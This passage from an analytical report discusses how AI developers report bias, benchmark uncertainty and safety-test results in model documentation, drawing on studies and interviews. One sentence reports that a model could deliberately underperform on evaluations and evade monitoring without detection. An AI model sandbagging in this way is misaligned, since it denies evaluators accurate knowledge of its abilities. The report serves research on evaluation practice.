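| Data and moderation labour | 91.9% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

Reuel and colleagues emphasize that developers averaged 0.77 on bias across all their reports, while outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The gap is real, but it partly reflects the method. The researchers found outside work by searching for evaluations of each topic, so outsiders who never looked at bias were left out of the average, while developers who omitted it scored zero. Developers' release reports that covered bias averaged 2.1. The larger problem is that two-thirds of the release reports didn't cover it at all.

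A high score also doesn't mean the test was good, because the researchers did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. A developer could earn a 3 by describing BBQ thoroughly, despite BBQ's gaps.

A company's reporting on bias is a poor guide to its reporting on disparate performance. Mistral's reporting averaged 0.27 on bias and 1.36 on disparate performance, while Anthropic's averaged 1.22 and 0.67. A buyer who wants to know whether a model works in Portuguese may therefore learn more from a company that publishes almost nothing on stereotypes.

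Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias and the environment has declined. Combining their quarterly scores into years gives this picture:

| Year | Reports | Bias | Disparate performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

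Scores fell steeply for environmental costs and moderately for bias, with most of the drop for bias coming between 2023 and 2024. The bias score rebounded to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, its highest since early 2023, but this was based on only 11 reports. A changing mix of companies could explain some of these changes, but not the decline in Meta's reporting on bias, which was strong for OPT and the first two Llama models but only vague for its latest release.

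Outside evaluators fill some of the gaps, mainly for popular models from the United States and China. Their work tends to come after release, when many customers have already chosen a model. Developers' results can be late too. OpenAI published its first fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model came out.

### Hard to measure, or low on the list

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who run, develop or oversee evaluations. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two in academia and one for a civil society group. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts, so the interviews can suggest motives but not show how common those motives are.

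Reuel and colleagues attribute some reporting gaps to real difficulty and others to developers' priorities. They say privacy and moderation labour are difficult to evaluate because reliable methods are lacking. This is more convincing for privacy, where a tester must find out what a model has memorized, than for labour, since a company can look up what it pays its contractors. Their main example of a gap caused by priorities is environmental impact. Developers evidently knew how to report it, since they used to do so before largely stopping.

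The reasons for leaving out bias are partly practical and partly political or commercial. Some developers consider bias too dependent on context to document, and an interviewee at a startup said that sensitive content was easier to measure than most of the other topics. But a model designer at an American company said that bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. An academic said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it can damage their reputation, which they think bias is less likely to do.

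Existing research gives some support to the claim that testing for bias is difficult. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias from leading conferences and found that 82% had no working definition of bias, 79.9% studied gender, and only 10.6% advised on how to apply the findings in real systems. A developer that wants to test for bias against a community in South Asia will find much less existing work to draw on than one that wants to test for gender stereotypes about jobs. But a shortage of methods can't explain why a company would publish less than it did two years earlier.

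### Whether fairness failure is an evaluation problem

Vladimirova and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue that unreliable evaluation is the main obstacle to progress on fairness in generative models. Developers have many techniques for reducing bias, but they can't show that one works if the result depends on the prompts, the scoring and the treatment of refusals. An apparent improvement might only mean that the model now refuses more often, or that the testers changed their questions.

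The researchers illustrated this by testing one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four ways. The model wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women who worked as chief executives, nurses, engineers or teachers. For each combination, the researchers used five wordings, two randomness settings and five repetitions, producing 3,200 texts across the four tests. They counted the texts that contained stereotyped keywords and compared the rate for the worst-affected group with a 5% threshold.

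| What the model wrote | Worst group's rate |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Human resources memo | 4% |

An auditor would have flagged the model for all four groups using only stories, but for none using only memos. Vladimirova and colleagues describe these as opposite fairness verdicts on the same model.

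The experiment shows clearly that the amount of stereotyped language depends on the task, but it is weaker evidence of unequal treatment. The threshold applies to each group's rate, not to the difference between groups, and the four groups looked nearly identical over the whole experiment. Stories may simply contain more of the listed words, whoever they are about. A publisher and a personnel department could still both use the table, because each can read the row for its own task, which would be more informative than the overall average.

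The researchers propose that developers publish a "Fairness Card" with any claim about fairness. The card would list the groups and combinations of groups tested, the prompts and their rewordings, the number of repetitions, the scoring method, and the refusal rate for each group. For a commercial product, it would also have to cover the filters and instructions around the model. The researchers concede that a company could still choose prompts that make its model look good.

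One objection to the proposal is that no model is fair in general. Ideas of fairness conflict, people in different places want different things, and whether a system treats people unfairly depends on where and how an organization uses it. On this view, standard tests would impose one set of norms on everyone, and whoever deploys the model should assess its fairness instead. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that deployers need comparable evidence precisely because settings differ.

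Both sides are partly right, as an invented example shows. A model that summarizes job applications misstates a qualification in 10% of cases when the applicant has a foreign degree and in 2% when the degree is domestic. The developer can measure that gap before release. Whether it causes foreign graduates to lose jobs depends on who applies, how many applicants the employer interviews, and whether a recruiter reads the original applications, so only the employer can test that. But an employer who knows the two error rates will know to have someone check the summaries for applicants with foreign degrees, so the developer can't justify leaving the rates out by saying that hiring conditions vary by employer.

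Anthropic already uses this kind of test to measure political even-handedness. It gives its model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, on 150 topics, and checks whether the model engages equally well with both. It measures refusals separately. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3% of cases, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Pairs of requests that differ only in a person's name, religion or dialect would similarly show whether the model serves some users worse than others.

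## Quantified uncertainty

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness had 1,350 pairs of requests, and a different 1,350 would have produced slightly different scores. To judge whether Mythos 5.1's 98.3% is really better than its predecessor's 94.9%, a reader needs to know how much such scores vary by chance, which is why Mitchell and colleagues asked in 2019 for uncertainty and variability to be reported. This variation is simple to calculate, but the choice of questions is only one of several reasons a published score can differ from what a buyer will get.

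### Six sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | Example | Can the developer put a number on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Another 500 questions would have given a different score | Yes, with a formula |
| Variation between runs | The model answers the same question differently the next day | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Prompt wording | A reworded question gets a different answer | Yes, for the rewordings tried |
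| Validity, whether the test measures what it names | A multiple-choice virology test may reward ruling out bad options more than laboratory skill | In part, by comparing the result with other tests or with real outcomes |
| Elicitation, whether the testers drew out the model's full ability | Better tools or instructions might have raised the score | In part, because more effort shows how far the score rises but not where it would stop |
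| The model's own confidence | The model claims to be 95% sure and is right 70% of the time | Yes, by comparing stated confidence with results |

Miscalibrated confidence is a fault in the model, while the other five are doubts about the measurement. Quantifying one doesn't quantify the rest. A developer could run the same 500 questions a hundred times and learn the model's average score to a tenth of a point without learning whether the questions were good.

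*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives an example of sensitivity to wording. A small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly chose option E on a hard problem about complex numbers. Given the same problem in seven other wordings, it chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no valid answer. On an easier problem, it got the original wording wrong but all seven rewordings right, so a test that used only the original would have understated its ability. These two problems were chosen as illustrations, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

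### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the average score is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above that average and a wrong one lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

When questions are independent, their variances add up, so the total over n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one:

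standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 85% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/500), or 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3 points, so the interval runs from roughly 82% to 88%. If the developer drew fresh questions many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score.

Whether that matters depends on the decision. A company that breaks even when 80% of answers are right can go ahead on this evidence. If the 85% came from only 50 questions, the margin would be 10 points, and the true score could easily be below 80%. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions.

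*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this method for language models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions, so the interval applies to that pool. A law firm whose clients ask quite different questions can't assume that the model's accuracy on them lies inside the interval.

### Comparing two models

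Now suppose a second model scores 87% on a different set of 500 questions. The variances of the two scores add, so the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, about 2.2 points. The lead is 2 points, plus or minus 4.3, so the second model could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to 6 points better. A buyer with any other reason to prefer the first model should choose it.

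The developer can do better by giving both models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model, and comparing the two models question by question removes that shared difficulty. In an invented example, model A gets 425 of 500 questions right and model B gets 435. The margin on B's lead depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| How the mistakes relate | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | B's lead |
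|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail on the same questions | 420 | 5 | 15 | 60 | 2 points, ±1.7 |
| The mistakes are unrelated | 370 | 55 | 65 | 10 | 2 points, ±4.3 |

In the upper row, the models differ on only 20 questions and B wins 15 of those, which is fairly good evidence that B is better. The totals of 85% and 87% are the same in both rows, so a reader who has only the totals can't tell which row applies. The general formula is

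√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. Miller recommends that developers publish the difference, its paired standard error and this correlation whenever they compare models on the same test.

All of these margins are too narrow if the questions come in groups. A reading test might have 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong, so they carry less information than 16 unrelated questions. If each group has m questions whose results have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r).

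Miller measured the effect with Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times the simple one. It was almost twice as large on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in several languages (2,500 questions in total), but only 10% larger on another reading test. The correction can change a conclusion. In Miller's example with invented models, one model leads another by 2.7 points on MGSM. If the questions were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points and the lead would look real. Accounting for grouping and pairing raises the margin of error to 3.4 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

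The even-handedness test has the same structure, with 1,350 pairs spread over 150 topics, or nine per topic. Mythos 5.1 improved by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points if all the pairs are independent. If the nine pairs on a topic always gave the same result, the test would in effect have only 150 observations, and the margin would be 4.1 points. The improvement is larger than the margin unless the correlation within topics exceeds about 0.65. That would be very high, so the newer model probably is more even-handed on this test.

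### More questions or more attempts

A developer can also have the model answer each question several times and average the results, which reduces only the variation due to randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

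Switching off the model's randomness can stop its answers varying between runs with less computation, but Miller advises against it unless customers will run the model that way. The score would then describe a different set-up. For example, on a true/false test where the model's chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one-third to certainty, its average score is 67%. If it always gives its more likely answer, it scores 75%.

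Many tests are too small for the comparisons people use them for. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 198 questions, the smallest difference it could detect that reliably is about 13 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. A developer can calculate this before running a test and skip the test if it is too small to detect the difference they are looking for.

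### When a test finds no failures

The standard formula doesn't work when a model answers every test question correctly. With p at 100%, the standard error is zero, which would mean that a perfect score on three questions proved the model perfect.

The right calculation starts from the failure rate that would make such a clean result surprising. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

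q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A test of 300 trials without a failure is encouraging but still consistent with as many as 10,000 failures in a million similar requests, though the true rate may be far lower. Readers can calculate this limit only if the developer reports the number of trials, as in "no failures in 300 trials" rather than "we observed no failures."

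Low scores have the same problem in reverse. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes ActiveVision, a test of 17 visual tasks with five items each. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the tasks. A model that could solve 45% of a task's items would still score zero out of five about one time in 20, so a zero on any single task is weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Over the whole test, Claude Fable 5 solved three of 85 items, or 3.5%. The standard formula gives a margin of 3.9 points, which puts the lower end of the interval below zero. The checklist for authors in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) warns about this mistake, with negative error rates as the example. An exact calculation gives an interval of roughly 1% to 10%.

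Red-team results usually don't fit the table, which applies only when trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. Red-teamers choose prompts to cause failures and change them in response to what they see. The 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to attack Fable 5.1, for example, were steps in a much smaller number of attempts. Dividing failures by requests in such a test doesn't give the failure rate in ordinary use, which is probably lower, or the success rate of a better attacker, which may be much higher. A prompt that turns up once in a million requests also does little damage by accident, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

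In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. Such a statement is more useful when accompanied by the number of testers, their skills and access, and how long they searched. Readers can then judge how hard the testers tried, although nobody can calculate a failure rate from these details.

### Right once and right every time

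An average score also doesn't show how errors are distributed across repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of this by Google researchers. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on every repeated attempt.

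The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They passed an average of 85.8% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When allowed several tries, they solved every family at least once. Weaker models had much larger gaps between their best and their consistent performance, up to 80 percentage points.

With four attempts at each variant, a model needs 16 correct answers to pass a family. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual pass rate is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. A company can look for those questions in advance and send them to a person, which it couldn't do if errors were random.

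But the 86% doesn't describe everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five existing models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. More than half of the questions include an image, and visual perception errors account for 73% of the wrong answers. A company that works only with text might see far fewer inconsistent results.

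Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes how the researchers calculated their intervals. They drew whole families at random with replacement, which preserves the grouping, and recalculated the score, repeating this 10,000 times. By the standard formula, a score of 85.8% on 136 families has a margin of about 6 points, so neighbouring models in the top five may well be equally reliable. Rojas also notes that small error rates compound when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, a task of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds.

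Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found similar gaps in AI agents. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy climbed steadily while reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another run, and their computing use varied widely. A customer who pays by usage therefore cannot be sure of the result or the bill.

Princeton also measures whether an agent's confidence is useful. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on the tasks the agent will solve than on those it won't. An agent that reports 70% confidence on everything and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Princeton found that calibration had noticeably improved in recent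 models, while discrimination had improved on some benchmarks and worsened on others. A hospital that wants doctors to review only the doubtful answers needs good discrimination, which a calibration figure doesn't measure.

### What developers report

Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests. The main exception was Meta's report on Llama 3, but Miller found faults in its confidence intervals. Those for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta ignored the grouping of questions. Others were too wide because Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests that give partial credit.

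In the same year, *BetterBench* (2024) made statistical significance one of its criteria for judging benchmarks. It expects benchmark designers to publish results from repeated runs of at least one model, with a measure of how much they vary, or to state that the benchmark always gives the same result. It argues that readers need this to know how much of a difference between models is noise. The criterion makes benchmark designers partly responsible for reporting uncertainty. If they omit error bars, developers who copy the benchmark's usual format may omit them too.

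Without an audit of such statements, evidence on current practice must come from individual documents. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time. All three included versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave none for o3 and Claude Opus 4. But Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, which the other two reported. Without those scores, a reader may be unable to tell whether even a precisely measured model score is alarming.

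The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic include uncertainty intervals. One of the widest is ±14 percentage points, around Anthropic's 60% result for API conversations about suicide and self-harm.

A range that wide means the result rests on few conversations. If 14 points is a 95% margin, the formula implies about 47 conversations. If it is one standard error, the formula implies only about 12, and the 95% margin would be 27 points. The difference matters to a counselling service, which would read the result as "probably 46% to 74%" in the first case and "probably 33% to 87%" in the second. In the same set of tests, the model responded appropriately in 100% of child safety conversations on Anthropic's website. If there were about 140 of these, as the API version's margin would imply if it is a 95% margin, a failure rate of up to 2% remains plausible.

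The result on legal work, 19.09% of 1,235 tasks, plus or minus 0.92 points, also needs a label because its range is too small to be the usual margin for one attempt per task. A single attempt at each task would give a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% margin of 2.2. The published range could be a standard error after several attempts per task, or it could cover only the variation between runs. According to the checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, authors should explain which source of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Two lines in a card's introduction would usually be enough.

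Anthropic expresses uncertainty in words for its most important conclusions. It judges "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of replacing rare expert talent in developing new biological weapons. It also raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. These judgements combine many kinds of evidence, and no formula would produce a reliable margin of error for them. Anthropic could still give rough probabilities, as weather forecasters do, so that readers could check over the years how often such judgements proved right.

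### Whether error bars give false precision

A confidence interval can mislead readers who assume it covers all the uncertainty in a result. In the virology test in OpenAI's report on o3, models picked one answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later published a harder recommended format in which the model must identify every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so that it could no longer separate the two models. A confidence interval on the original tie would have shown how large a gap could have been missed by chance, but it would not have accounted for the effect of the format.

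Uncertainty about a test's validity is often larger than its sampling error. ActiveVision and *Humanity's First Exam* both contain visual questions that people find easy. On ActiveVision, the best model scored 10.6%, against 96.1% for three human participants, while leading models scored 96% to 98% on a single try at *Humanity's First Exam*. The results don't conflict, because the tests cover different tasks and different models. A developer that reported either score as performance on "basic visual tasks" would badly mislead readers, and adding an interval of a few points would make the claim look more trustworthy.

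The evaluation set-up has similarly large effects. Changing only the judge's instructions shifted DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points, while the margin of sampling error on 500 questions is about 3 points. Confidence intervals also don't account for mistakes, such as OpenAI's misconfigured health benchmark.

These are good reasons to label an interval carefully, but they don't justify leaving it out. Without one, a reader can't rule out chance as the explanation for a difference in scores. How much sampling error matters also depends on the size of the test. On 10,000 independent questions, it is under one point, and a developer should put its effort into testing a second format or improving its prompts. On a small test, chance may matter as much as anything else. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of knowledge about biological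 weapons with 33 questions, where a score of 50% would have a margin of error of 17 points.

A developer can address part of the larger doubt by publishing results under several conditions, which for the virology test would mean reporting results for both formats. The spread between them shows readers how far the conclusion depends on the tester's choice of format. It isn't a confidence interval, because nobody drew the formats at random and the range has no probability attached to it.

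Weak prompts or missing tools usually make a model look less able than it is, so a low score on a dangerous task is better evidence of the model's minimum ability than of its maximum. Models may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Underestimating a model's ability is the most serious error for a biosecurity team, though a customer choosing a coding assistant would be pleased to find it more able than expected.

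### A reporting standard for safety tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard that covers most of these doubts. It applies to benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and many of them correspond to a source of doubt:

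| Source of doubt | What a developer reports under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | The number of test items and a measure of uncertainty |
| Variation between runs | The number of runs |
| Wording and format | The type of question, the scoring method, and results under alternative conditions |
| Validity | The threat the test is relevant to, a sample question and answer, and a comparison with human performance |
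| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and how the testers drew out the model's ability |

The checklist has no item for the model's own confidence. Under two of its other items, a developer should state in advance, if it can, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. These statements make an interval much more useful. If a developer has said that a score below 40% rules out a danger, then a score of 35% plus or minus 3 percentage points rules it out by that standard, but 35% plus or minus 10 does not.

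Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share these with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish the body's confirmation that it has seen them. Developers would then have a weaker excuse for keeping the other details secret, and that excuse hardly applies to a sample size or a confidence interval.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the three reports from spring 2025, which were published before the standard was. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were judging by their own criteria, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria compared, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, but no single report met nearly that many for any one test. OpenAI's account of a laboratory protocol test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's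 best account met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

No report met the remaining seven criteria, which include a sample question, full details of elicitation, and conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong. These gaps concern validity and elicitation, where readers depend most on a description because a formula helps least. Sampling error is much easier to report because the developer can calculate it from the number of questions and the score, which it already has.

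STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is, so a poor test can meet every criterion. It also leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. McCaslin and colleagues expect that STREAM could be extended fairly easily to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves. Most of its items would suit a test of medical advice or translation just as well, with patients' questions or interview transcripts in place of laboratory protocols.

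## The reasons developers give for leaving these items out

A developer that has run a test already knows how many questions it asked and which settings the model had, and could publish both in one line. A lack of information therefore can't explain every gap in release documentation. Researchers have asked developers for their reasons, which are of four kinds:

- They cannot know the fact, because nobody could find it out before release at any price.
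- They do not know how to find it out, although a specialist could.
- They prefer not to say. This includes developers who could easily find out but spend their time on something else.
- They think it is not their job, because someone else should report it.

Each kind needs a different remedy. A course in safety testing would help a developer who doesn't know how to measure bias, but it wouldn't lead a company to publish bias measurements that it keeps private.

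### Who the researchers interviewed

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, and presented the results in 2026 at CHI, a large human-computer interaction conference. Nine worked in industry at least part of the time, and the rest worked in universities or on their own. Six had a model with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes and covered how people chose what to test, what to report and who should write it.

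Nine participants also let Tang and colleagues analyse their documentation. The researchers published extracts with names removed and anything traceable reworded, so outsiders can't compare the extracts with the original cards.

Fourteen of the 17 participants fine-tuned existing models, and only two built foundation models, the large general models that others start from. All of them lived in the United States or the EU. They had volunteered for a study of documentation, so they probably care about it more than the average uploader does. Interviews like these can identify developers' reasons but can't establish how common each one is.

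Two older studies are useful for comparison. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 14 employees of one large technology company, each interviewed twice in the summer of 2020. Between interviews, the researchers asked them to document a dataset of their own by answering 51 questions from a published template. *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation* (Chang and Custis, 2022) is based on conversations with 24 practitioners at large technology corporations, AI platform companies and consulting firms. Both studies predate the chatbot boom, and the first concerns datasets, not models.

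### Doubts that anyone reads the warnings

Some of the 17 developers questioned whether the norms of "responsible AI" (work on fairness, safety and transparency) apply to people who share models for free. Open-source programmers have long preferred short instructions and informal help. The developer of a story-writing model said his users tend to skip the documentation and ask him questions on the chat service Discord, because the community prefers "word of mouth".

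Developers who wrote more got little response from readers. A university researcher who had worked on a foundation model documented its ethical considerations at length and never received a comment on the section about bias and limitations. Another developer's team described in its model card how it had removed material from the training data at the owners' request and tried to get the model to misbehave. He said readers told him this was good, "but they don't find it necessary."

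But a lack of comments is poor evidence that nobody used a warning. A reader who learns from a card that a model is unsuitable will usually choose another one. The invented company that avoids a $400,000 loss has no reason to write to the developer and may never download the model. People are more likely to write when they can't find something. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2025), in *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards*, studied 11,278 discussions on Hugging Face and note that users often ask questions in such forums. If so, a section that answers readers' questions well should attract fewer comments than one that doesn't.

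In Hugging Face's survey, bias, risks and limitations ranked second among the sections readers open first, which suggests that people do read them. But only two of the eight respondents were machine learning engineers, and the ranking may partly reflect the questionnaire, since the order in which people said they read the sections was close to the order in which the survey listed them.

A developer also hears from only part of the audience through chat. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, draws on 12 interviews with technical and policy specialists who interpret such results, including people who run evaluations for government agencies. People in those roles are unlikely to go on Discord to ask a hobbyist about a model, but they may still read the card.

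### Reporting what is easiest to measure

One participant, who fine-tunes models for research, said that when choosing what to test, he "would pick whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable to document." He considered reliability worth reporting because researchers had already developed good measures for it. He said toxicity and bias were "way too hard" because, like sarcasm, they vary between cultures.

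A second developer tested his model for bias with FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by gender, race and age. He chose it because it was easy to add to his code and because other developers had used it, so he could compare results. He didn't report hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, because he rarely saw companies using benchmarks for them. If many developers reason this way, these benchmarks will stay rare because each developer is waiting for others to use them first.

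*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with published ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained which factors influence its accuracy. Half of the cards came from a list of good examples chosen by earlier researchers, so ordinary cards probably do worse.

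Tang and colleagues dispute the claim that bias is too hard to measure. They reply that researchers have measured both bias and toxicity across cultures, for example with the versions of the BBQ stereotype test for Pakistan and India. Still, the difficulty is real. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what counts as harm. His team held several training sessions and rounds of labelling before its experts agreed well enough. Li and colleagues also cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks, 94% of which disclosed some uncertainty about the correct labels.

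A hobbyist can't assemble a panel of psychiatrists but can run an existing test and name the country it was written for. A developer with a panel can report how much its members disagreed. An invented example would be "All three clinicians judged 4% of replies harmful, and at least one judged 15% harmful." A counselling service could treat the lower figure as a minimum and use the higher one to plan how many replies its staff should check.

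### No benchmark for the actual use

The developer of the story-writing model left standard benchmark results out of his card. "You don't need math QA benchmarks for story writing," he said, and he knew of no good benchmark for storytelling. Instead, he gave successive versions of the model the same prompt and judged whether the stories had improved.

He is right that a mathematics score would help his users very little. Other participants published such scores anyway. One admitted that leaderboards give an incomplete picture of a model but thought they offered a first impression. In the extracts from participants' cards, tables of benchmark scores often came with little explanation of what the tests measure or how to interpret the results.

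The lack of a standard benchmark is a weak reason for reporting nothing, because the developer already had his own test. Suppose he generates 60 pairs of stories, one from his fine-tuned model and one from the model he started with, and a reader who doesn't know which is which prefers the fine-tuned model's story in 42 pairs. That is 70%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points by the standard formula, so the fine-tuning probably did improve the stories. He couldn't compare this result with a competitor's, but a publisher deciding whether to install the fine-tuned version doesn't need that comparison.

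The benchmark builders from industry whom Li and colleagues interviewed did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on red-teaming, usage logs and user feedback, which they could keep up to date. Companies rarely share the results of such evaluations. A missing benchmark can therefore explain why a model card has no comparable score, but not why it has no evidence at all.

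### Misuse as a guess

A developer of text-to-image models told Tang and colleagues that listing misuse was "a speculative guess", because anyone can download his model and he can't see what they do with it. He said he could state the intended use precisely for an earlier model, which detected empathy in text. He had asked colleagues to try the new model, but found this too unsystematic. He then turned to his company's lawyers, who told him about kinds of misuse he hadn't thought of.

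The lawyers' contribution weakens his claim. He could not have predicted those cases alone, but a colleague could have. He still cannot know before release how many people will misuse the model or what new methods they will invent. A model card can warn about fraud or fake intimate images without that information.

Practitioners had the same trouble before generative models. Several people Chang and Custis interviewed found questions about possible use and misuse particularly difficult, and one said "we don't know what we don't know". When Heger and colleagues asked whether there were tasks for which people should not use a dataset, five participants answered with some version of "no". Others confused unsuitable uses with prohibited ones, listing only what company policy or regulation forbade, such as targeting advertisements at individuals. One participant objected to speculating about harm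 at all and wanted to document approved uses instead.

One of the cards that Tang and colleagues reproduce shows how much a developer can write without predicting anything. It rules out using the model to assess people for jobs, education or credit, or to produce summaries that must be reliable. Its risk section, however, gives generic warnings that the model may contain stereotypes or make errors. The developers could rule out uses by considering the consequences of a mistake, but they would have needed a test to state how often the model makes one.

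### No training in safety evaluation

Running such a test takes skills that many developers lack. "People building the models, they are not necessarily trained for this task," said the university researcher who had worked on a foundation model. His team tried to provoke bad output informally, by chatting with the model. He knew that a useful entry on hallucinations would need to cover which kinds occur and how often. Without a systematic method, his team could only tell readers that such models hallucinate and warn them not to rely on the output.

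One developer, by contrast, worked at a company whose ethics team contacted his group, tried to make the model produce offensive content, and helped write the section on bias and risks. He said it was the only section that developers hadn't written.

The best extract in the study shows what such support can achieve. The card's writers gave a model photographs of people, asked it to write a CV, a dating profile or an account of a recent arrest for each person, and looked for differences in its language. They separately reported its accuracy on gender, race and age, with standard deviations. They also disclosed that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked, which is information a hospital or school could act on immediately.

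It is plausible that the ethics team made the difference, but this doesn't prove it, because a company that pays for such a team probably values documentation in other ways too. Hugging Face's survey gives the explanation some support, since its respondents found the sections on uses and on limitations and risks the hardest to write. Most of them were not machine learning engineers, so engineers aren't the only people who have this difficulty.

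Lack of training can also keep people from seeing why a question matters. In the 2020 interviews, participants needed prompting, some more than once, before they connected the template's questions with fairness or safety. A policy manager told Chang and Custis that teams had great difficulty understanding why the questions in a model card were relevant to their work. People who don't see the relevance may leave a section blank without feeling unsure about it.

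### Weaknesses, copyright and competitors

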